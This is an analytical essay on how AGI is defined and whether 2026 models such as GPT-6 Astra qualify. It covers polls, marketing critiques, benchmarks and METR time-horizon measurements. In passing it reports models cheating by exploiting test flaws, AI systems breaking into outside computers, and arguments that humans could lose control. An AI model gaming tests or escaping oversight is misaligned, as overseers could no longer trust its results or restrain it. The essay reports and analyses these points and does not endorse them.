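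People easily attribute minds to machines. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned the user's statements into questions, as a therapist might. His secretary had watched him build it for months and knew how simple it was, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Modern chatbots are far more fluent, so an explainer that adds consciousness to the definition of AGI encourages a mistake readers are already inclined to make.

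Consciousness is also the most misleading of the features that popular accounts commonly add to the definition of AGI. No accepted test can detect consciousness in a machine, so no one could show whether one meets a definition that requires it. A machine that isn't conscious could still take people's jobs or help someone build a weapon. Consciousness matters to whether a machine should have rights, but a machine could be conscious without being able to do much.

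### Arrival as a single moment

In films, machine intelligence arrives on a specific date. Musser begins with two examples: HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, starts operating on 12 January 1992, and Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, becomes a new kind of intelligence on 29 August 1997. Live Science also treats the arrival of real AGI as a single moment. It identifies that moment with the "singularity", a point after which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, and attributes this view to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. But its summary of Kurzweil's forecast has three stages: AGI this decade, superintelligence in the 2030s and direct connections between brains and AI in 2045.

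Abilities that improve at different rates reach human level at different times. Todd describes both range and skill as continuous and any exact threshold as arbitrary. He prefers the milestones of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is AI that can do all of an AGI developer's coding, followed by AI that can do all of the developer's research, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and finally superintelligence. Each milestone still needs its own threshold, but someone can forecast AI that does the coding without also predicting the end of human control.

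Giving a single date for AGI's arrival is a fair simplification in a forecast or contract that needs one. It misleads readers if they conclude that nothing important will happen before then. Science News points out that AI has already changed how scientists design drug molecules and how students do their homework, although people disagree about whether AGI is near.

### One machine or all of them

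For a forecast, IBM cites the 2047 estimate from Grace's survey, which asked about "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task". That question is about what machines can do collectively. If each task had its own specialized machine, such as one that could translate but not drive, machines would outperform people at every task without any of them being an AGI.

Conversely, a laboratory might build a machine that could learn any job, yet have only enough computer chips to run a few hundred copies. It would have AGI, but most people would still have jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids this confusion with the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacentre", which Todd quotes, because it describes a population of machines as well as the ability of each.

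Wages and employment depend on total capacity, so IBM's forecast would suit an article about work, but it is a poor guide to when one system will be able to do everything. The distinction is less sharp when a language model can call on other programs to cover its weaknesses, as Musser reports that current ones do. A chess engine and a translation program that the same model calls on are arguably parts of one system, unlike a thousand unconnected machines.

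### The feared effect as part of the definition

McKinsey defines AGI in the middle of a sentence about prominent people who warn that it would put civilization "under serious threat", so readers encounter the definition and the threat together, although the article later quotes several sceptics. Zeteo lists AGI among the words needed to understand the "AI Apocalypse", though its definition contains nothing alarming. Krueger told Scienceline that humans might no longer be in control once we reach AGI.

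He may be right, but this needs an argument. A capable machine controls nothing until someone gives it access to money, weapons or other computers, or it gains access itself. Whether it would then use that access against people depends on its goals and on how well its owners can restrain it. A definition of "AGI" that includes humans losing control assumes all these steps, so someone who doubts one of them seems to doubt that the machine can exist.

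Including the effect in the definition can also make people complacent. Todd complains that calling current systems AGI invites the reply that AGI can't be such a big deal, since the world looks much the same. Someone who expected AGI to cause a catastrophe on arrival could draw the same conclusion after a year without one. The term "transformative AI" also refers to an effect, but does so explicitly and without specifying which abilities would produce it.

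### What the public knows

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Almost half said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022.

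Few members of the public seem to know the term "AGI", but the evidence for this is weak. Todd writes that about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference knew what the letters stand for, compared with only 10% of the public. The conference figure probably comes from an informal survey. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at the NeurIPS conference in late 2024 what "AGI" stood for, and 63% answered correctly. With a sample this small, the true share could easily have been 50% or 75%. The blogger repeated the survey a year later with 115 people.

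The 10% figure has a different origin and is best treated as a guess, because it isn't based on a survey sample or question. nablatheta paid for several polls of the American public but left this question out because a few conversations with strangers suggested that the share who knew would round down to zero.

The closest measurement is for another abbreviation, LLM. YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans in April that tools like ChatGPT are built on LLMs and asked what the letters stood for. 34% correctly chose or gave "large language model", and 48% were not sure. Among Generation Z, 60% answered correctly, compared with 18% of baby boomers. A similar question about AGI would need careful wording in the United States, because the letters also stand for "adjusted gross income" (Merriam-Webster, *AGI*), which would be a correct answer if the question gave no context.

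Pollsters can avoid the problem by describing the technology, but the result depends on the description. Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked American adults in 2021 and 2023 about a computer that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Agreement that such a machine was possible grew between the surveys. People agreed less strongly that anyone should build it, and most rejected giving it the same rights as a human being, more firmly in 2023 than in 2021.

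The blogger's polls described superhuman AI instead. In mid-2025, only 25% of respondents thought it would ever be possible, and about half a year later 35% did. When asked about building superintelligent AI, 6% called it a good idea and 75% a bad one. These figures deserve some caution because the polling company's terms did not allow the blogger to name it. The blogger, who surveys other people's knowledge of AGI, also conflates it with superintelligence by presenting the 25% as the share who believe AGI is possible, although the question was about superhuman AI.

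### Polls on human survival

People can worry about the technology without knowing the term "AGI". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and the rest somewhat concerned.

In a poll that asked about likelihood, far fewer voters, 27% of 3,008, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll of registered voters ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the summer's news about AI systems breaking into outside computers, so opinion may have changed between the two polls. But the wording alone could explain much of the gap, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably be very concerned and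 still call it unlikely.

Fear of extinction also does not make AI a high political priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Concern about AI ending humanity has become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

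None of these questions mentions AGI. The closest is from a September 2026 CNN poll, in which nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY*. Such AI would be closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The polls show widespread unease about powerful AI, but not what people think a human-level machine would do.

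### The argument that AGI is a marketing term

Hanna and Bender argue more bluntly that the confusion exists because companies benefit from it. They say "AGI" now suggests something of awesome power without committing anyone to a particular product, as "AI" did before advertisers overused it. Investors and governments then pay for the promise. At the January 2025 White House press conference launching Stargate, a huge programme of data centres, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank said that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

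Hanna and Bender argue that the promise of AGI also excuses companies and politicians from dealing with present problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed worries about AI's emissions, arguing that AGI will solve climate change. If AGI will soon provide for everyone, there seems less reason to protect wages or public services now. Hanna and Bender see predictions of doom as part of the same myth, because people who expect a machine to save or destroy humanity will neglect everything else. They connect this talk to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had passed shortly before they wrote.

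Others make parts of the same argument. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI's supposed power to transform society as central to the companies' sales pitch. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, focuses more on science and argues that the goal has drawn researchers into controversy instead of helping them agree on what to pursue. Even Amodei, whose company builds some of the most capable systems, has called AGI a "marketing term", according to Zeteo.

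The criticism about accountability is the hardest to answer. Zeteo also reports that Sam Altman expects OpenAI to reach AGI by the end of 2026. Unless he ties that forecast to a definition, no result the following January could show he was wrong. OpenAI and Microsoft needed more precise terms in their own contract, and eventually replaced its AGI clause with dates and a cap on payments.

A company's motives for using a term do not determine whether the technology is real. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as programs that are good only at predicting words, and doubt that they could do science by themselves or fix social problems. Their doubt about science looks weaker now that language models have solved open problems in mathematics, but their doubt about social problems is more convincing. For example, California's governor has suggested AI as a remedy for homelessness, but a city with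 a housing shortage would still need more homes.

Talk of AGI may also not have freed the companies from public pressure. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But Hanna and Bender were writing mainly about influence over politicians, who can ignore the public on an issue that few voters rank among their top concerns.

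Todd defends the idea of AGI while accepting that the word is fuzzy. A vague term can still refer to a real change, just as historians disagree about when the industrial revolution began but few doubt that it happened. He thinks it makes sense to draw the line near human level because a machine with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything they do could work without them and would be more like a large addition to the workforce.

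Todd defends "AGI" as a term for a broad direction of change, which is how he uses it. The term does not help anyone judge a company's deadline or a request for public money, and for those purposes he would rather drop it. He suggests naming specific abilities instead, which an investor or legislator could check. Examples include automating AI research, doing most remote work for no more than a skilled person costs, and running the factories that make the machines' own chips.

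## Whether AGI has already arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", but neither he nor Brockman named a test that Astra had passed.

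### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman was vague about the date as well as the definition. At the briefing he suggested that people might one day trace the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was now more a matter of mission and spirit, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Before the release, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he had said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

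The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which the article wrongly attributes to the company's charter. That phrase does not provide a test for AGI either. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian computing magazine Information Age that it does not specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI. Sam Altman had said shortly before that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

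Huang made the claim without qualification, in reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. Nvidia made the chips in that data centre and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so both men had a commercial reason to celebrate. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

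In March, Huang had made a similar claim using a specific definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang said that it already could, and added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. This is a poor test of general intelligence, because nearly everyone with general intelligence would fail it, and an AI might pass it with a single lucky product. The available evidence about AI in business is also much less favorable. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco and lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because it fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

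### Tests without a pass mark

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the past 75 years. Few gave a clear result. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and the society could cite only earlier GPT models for it. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that, in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The society also had to rely on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain from its design.

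Other proposed tests require a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A language model cannot attempt this unless someone connects it to a robot.

Astra does have scores on many newer tests. The society lists 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores show that Astra is better at advanced mathematics than at routine computer work, but none of the tests has a score at which a machine becomes an AGI. Brockman could therefore fairly cite the FrontierMath result to support his view, and a sceptic could fairly cite the AutomationBench result against it.

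### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

One test in the society's comparison does have a pass mark. In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and they agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. If a panel of judges decides that AI has succeeded at eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000.

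In the table, a dash means that none of the scores above bears directly on the task.

| Task | Standard | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Ordinary adult | – |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | – |
| Write obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | – |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score on the adapted harness |
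| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | – |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets different tasks |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | The best humans | – |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | The best humans | – |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | The best humans | A proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem by an unreleased OpenAI model |
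| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | The best humans | Astra did this for the proposed Navier–Stokes proof |

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra has its best case on the video game task, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are small grids of coloured cells and the bet covers almost any game. It also has a good case on the last task, because it converted a proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem into a form a computer could check. That famous problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. But the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. For most of the other tasks, nobody has run the test, so whether Astra would succeed is unknown.

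The pass mark is also higher than it looks. A machine that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the four that only the most accomplished people can manage. Most novelists never win a Pulitzer, and those who do usually can't write machine-checkable mathematics. Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks describe superintelligence is fair. Passing would be strong evidence that a machine was at least an AGI, as Marcus and Brundage say, but a machine could fail and still be as capable as any individual person.

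### The argument that language models are already AGI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced the arrival of AGI in 2023, three years before Brockman. Their Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer built in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it to do many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to see early language models the same way, as machines that already had "the key property of generality" even though later ones improved on them.

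Their definition requires range but no particular level of skill, and by that standard they are right. But a general-purpose computer like ENIAC can run any program that a faster one can, given enough time and memory, so the remaining improvements are in speed, size and reliability. Nobody has shown anything similar for language models. A model that cannot keep track of a month-long project will not necessarily manage it with more time to think. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly doubts that Turing would have applied his idea of a universal computer to intelligence.

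A more demanding case for "yes" appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They ask for depth as well as breadth, and sort the evidence into three tiers:

- ordinary conversation and literacy, at the level of the Turing test
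- expert work, such as gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields
- revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few people ever make

They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and argued that a person doesn't have to reach the third to be considered generally intelligent. They also argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfect knowledge, a human-like mind or mastery of every field, since no individual has all of these. Nor did they think it requires a body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and no one thought him less intelligent for it.

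Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, pointed out that the definition measures machines against human tasks, some of which involve moving about, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They could resolve this tension by stating that only non-physical tasks count, as DeepMind's Levels of AGI does.

A harder problem for Chen and colleagues is that their evidence falls short of their definition. Olympiad medals show that a model can do some very difficult things, but the definition requires almost all the things people can do. In the months before Astra, Todd listed tasks at which the best models were still worse than almost all humans, including hiring and supervising someone to decorate a bathroom. Chen and colleagues can reply that every person can't do some things either. But a person who has never hired a decorator can learn how, whereas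 a model with fixed settings may repeat its mistakes with the next decorator. On slow learning, they argue that a chess master who needed ten years of practice is as good as one who needed a single year. That is true of their chess, but we can infer little from it about how either would cope with a job that neither had learned.

Some claims of AGI rest on much less. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, has suggested that a kind of AGI already exists because Claude can program about as well as the company's best engineers. Programming is an unusually useful skill, but it is only one skill. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that when companies offer definitions like this, they become tied to the features of the companies' own products.

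### What the sceptics require

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He is probably right, since leading models still get simple questions about pictures wrong. But his standard makes it very easy to deny that AGI has arrived, because one missing ability is enough, whereas Morris and colleagues required AGI to handle only most tasks.

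*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a direct reply to the *Nature* article. It defines AGI as robust and flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say that this was the original meaning and that economic definitions are recent attempts to weaken it. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people at work, so the economic version is at least as old as theirs.

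Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same answers. Their main example is an experiment in which people and language models judged whether news sources were reliable. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. This is a serious weakness in the models' behaviour, so a test that scored confidence along with the verdict would detect it without anyone looking inside the model. The researchers' appeal to hidden processes also fits badly with the definition they cite from Legg and Hutter, which counts only the rewards an agent collects.

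One of their arguments has quickly become outdated. They discounted early AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems had remained unsolved through obscurity rather than difficulty. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Their criticism of reliability holds up better. Huxiu reports that the length of task a model can complete on its own falls from about 12 hours to 70 minutes when testers require an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

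The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, takes the objection about behaviour further. A gigantic table that listed a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that we infer intelligence from a person's good answers because we know they came from a human brain, whereas a computer's did not. The table does show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But Maudlin treats the inference as a search for the best explanation, and a stored reply is a bad explanation for how a machine plays an unfamiliar game or proves a new theorem. His argument also matters only for definitions that depend on how a machine works, and an employer who wants a contract drafted has no reason to mind how the machine does it.

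Goertzel, who defines AGI by the ability to learn, also answers "not yet", partly because he sees no creative spark in Astra. A few writers go further and believe that AGI will never arrive. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that it is impossible, and attacks the standard reply that brains are physical systems, computers can simulate physical systems, and so a computer could do whatever a brain does. The reply does leave a gap, since a program might exist in principle without anyone being able to find it. Pointing out this gap removes one argument that AGI is possible but doesn't show that it is impossible, and machines have meanwhile acquired many abilities without simulating a brain.

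### One model or several

Different AI systems produced the most impressive results of 2026. Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the full score on ARC-AGI-3. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that GPT-6 Astra had only formalized and checked it. The AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny and warned against crediting Astra with another system's work.

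The best results from every model, taken together, describe a machine that no one can use. The case is less clear when the models all come from one laboratory. OpenAI could build software that sent each request to whichever of its models was best at it, and the combination would arguably be one system. It would probably do better than Astra alone, because Artificial Analysis found that the older GPT-5.6 Sol produced better office work than Astra. But OpenAI would have to build and test that system, since errors can arise when work passes from one model to another.

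Marcus and Brundage's rules permit moderate tailoring for each task, using around $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they rule out ten completely separate systems. If OpenAI's models counted together, the Navier–Stokes proof could meet the task of making a great discovery. The proof would have to hold up, and the judges would have to accept mathematics as science and find that people had helped very little.

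### How the verdict changes with the definition

The next table applies the main definitions to the strongest systems of late 2026. The verdicts are judgements based on published evidence, because nobody has run a complete test for any of the definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level | Language models have had this since about 2023 | Yes |
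| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and expert depth, as in an individual person | Expert results in many fields, but weak learning on the job | Yes by their three tiers, doubtful by "almost all tasks" |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | The median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | GPT-5.5 equalled or beat experts on 84.9% of GDPval tasks | Arguable, if most tasks on the list are short |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten mental domains | The last published score is GPT-5's 57%, with zero for memory storage | Not shown |
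| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Full marks on short games, no test of languages or trades | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | The best agent completed 15.8% of freelance projects in July | No |
| Grace's high-level machine intelligence | Machines together outperform people at every task | Robots cannot yet do about a quarter of physical job tasks | No |
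| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Good partial evidence on two or three | No, with a year left |

The same models get answers ranging from "yes" to "no", depending on the definition of AGI. Definitions that a machine can meet with short tasks tend to give "yes", while those that involve long projects, lasting memory or physical work tend to give "no" or have no result. When OpenAI's president made his claim, the company's models had not met its best-known definition.

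Earlier in the year, Todd concluded that AGI had not yet arrived under the definitions of DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, or OpenAI. The case for DeepMind's "Competent AGI" has grown stronger since then, mainly because Astra is much better at using a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes on an average OSWorld task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and succeeds more often. AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it has still not arrived.

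### Whether AGI is an essentially contested concept

If the verdict depends on the definition, more evidence might never settle the question. Gallie's account of contested concepts explains why some disputes about words never end. A word of praise such as "democracy" names an achievement with several parts. One person thinks democracy is mainly about elections, and another thinks it is mainly about equality. Both can give good reasons, but neither can prove the other wrong. Gallie thought such disputes were genuine and reasonable even though argument could not resolve them.

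AGI fits this description quite well. Companies want credit for achieving it, and it combines range, skill, learning and independence. Chen and colleagues give most weight to range and expert skill, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues care more about reliability in new situations. No test score could settle which of these matters more.

Much of the dispute would disappear, however, if each definition had its own name. Marcus calls Astra a genuine advance, and Brockman has not claimed that it can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The remaining disagreements would be about facts that can be tested, such as whether Astra has many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, as Marcus expects. His bet with Brundage is good evidence that the concept is not hopelessly contested. The two men disagreed strongly about the future of AI but still agreed on ten tasks, the number an AI must pass,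 and a date. They left the judges to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber", so there may be a smaller dispute about definitions in 2028.

The lack of a shared definition also doesn't support the answer "no", though people often use it that way. Huxiu argues that AGI has not arrived because experts would stop disagreeing if it had. But people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing however capable the machine became. Rebecca Johnson says she does not believe that Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a reason not to answer the question, and it counts equally against a confident "not yet".

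### Whether generality is always relative

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more formal objection. It argues that a system is general only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of possible tasks weighted by how often each comes up. Good results on one distribution do not guarantee good results on another. The paper concludes that the success of language models is evidence of competence on the particular mixtures of questions people have given them, not of general intelligence in an unrestricted sense.

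An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a model and a person each attempt three kinds of task. The last two columns show how much of an exam and of a job each kind makes up.

| Task | Model's score | Person's score | Share of exam | Share of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 95% | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Office documents | 85% | 80% | 40% | 35% |
| Month-long projects | 20% | 80% | 10% | 60% |

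The overall score is the average of the task scores, weighted by each task's share. On the exam, the model gets 83.5% and the person gets 55%. In the job, the model gets 46.5% and the person gets 77.5%. Their abilities are the same in both calculations, so which of them is more capable depends on which mixture of tasks matters.

The term can still be useful. Inflation also depends on how much weight statisticians give to rent, food and fuel, but they publish the weights, so people who spend their money differently can work out their own figure. Anyone making a claim about AGI likewise needs to say which tasks they counted and how much weight they gave each one. The phrase "human cognitive tasks" describes the range of tasks so loosely that supporters can think of exams while sceptics think of jobs.

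Once the distribution is public, testers can estimate a machine's failure rate by random sampling. If a machine passes all of 300 tasks drawn at random, its failure rate on that distribution is probably below 1%, because a machine that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. The result would not carry over to a different mixture of tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly says that current benchmarks do not cover everything general intelligence needs, which is a reason to sample a wider range of tasks.

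*The Relativity of AGI* also concludes that forecasts of AGI have no formal meaning unless they specify a distribution, and that a system with limited resources cannot certify its own generality. The first point is a fair criticism of Brockman and Huang, who specified no distribution. The second is less troubling in practice, since outside testers can certify the system. The argument does rule out a machine that is general on every possible distribution, but people are not general in that sense either.

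The choice of weights matters so much because current systems have such uneven abilities. If the model in the example scored 80% or more on month-long projects, it would equal or beat the person on every row, and therefore on any mixture of tasks. Likewise, a real machine that did at least as well as skilled people on every task anyone listed would count as AGI whatever weights people chose. The models of late 2026 fall far short of skilled people on projects that take a person weeks.

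## Which capabilities would make AGI transformative or dangerous

A machine that scored 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues would match a well-educated adult in ten mental domains. The world already has hundreds of millions of such adults, and one more would not transform or endanger it. The machine's effect would depend mostly on properties that tests of human ability leave out, often because people hardly differ in them. One example is the ability to make ten thousand copies of itself, which no person has.

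The table shows how three of the main definitions treat the properties that matter most.

| Property | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone on long tasks | Rated on a separate scale | Not required | Required |
| Automating AI research | One skill among many | Not tested | One job among many |
| Copying and speed | Not covered | Speed only, up to human level | Not mentioned |
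| Hacking | One skill among many | Not tested | One job among many |
| Physical action | Not required | Left out | Included where people pay for it |

### Working alone on long tasks

Autonomy raises both the value of a system and the damage it can do before anyone notices. An assistant that needs a new instruction every ten minutes can do only as much as its user has time to supervise. If it could work alone for a week, the same person could direct dozens of projects, but might find out a week late that one had gone wrong.

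The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model runs for eight hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for a day, because most of the tasks are well-specified programming problems, and the human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be.

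METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Huxiu's figures of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 19 seconds. This is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure, including very short ones. The estimate still helps explain why a model with a long horizon can be a poor choice for unsupervised work.

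Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), and have since grown faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast, made when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. She expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks of that forecast, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. By that estimate, Astra reached the top of Cotra's range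 when it came out in September, almost four months before the end of the year.

The exact time horizons are much less certain than the trend. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the human times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

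Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Getting from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than getting from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

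Time horizons look far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use by their own staff. Naam's ratios imply that models reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam discusses the objection that staff may give models some impossible tasks. If more than one task in five were impossible, no model could reach 80% success. The 50% level is less sensitive to this problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on real work, well short of a working week.

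Judgement seems to be a large part of the difference. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the results useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings suggest improvement, though they are hard to reconcile with a complete failure. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI repeated its test of AI on its own staff's work with six models, including these two, and that none met its standard for an employee.

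### Automating AI research

AI research differs from other occupations because it produces better AI. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do this research themselves. Whether the process accelerates without limit depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder.

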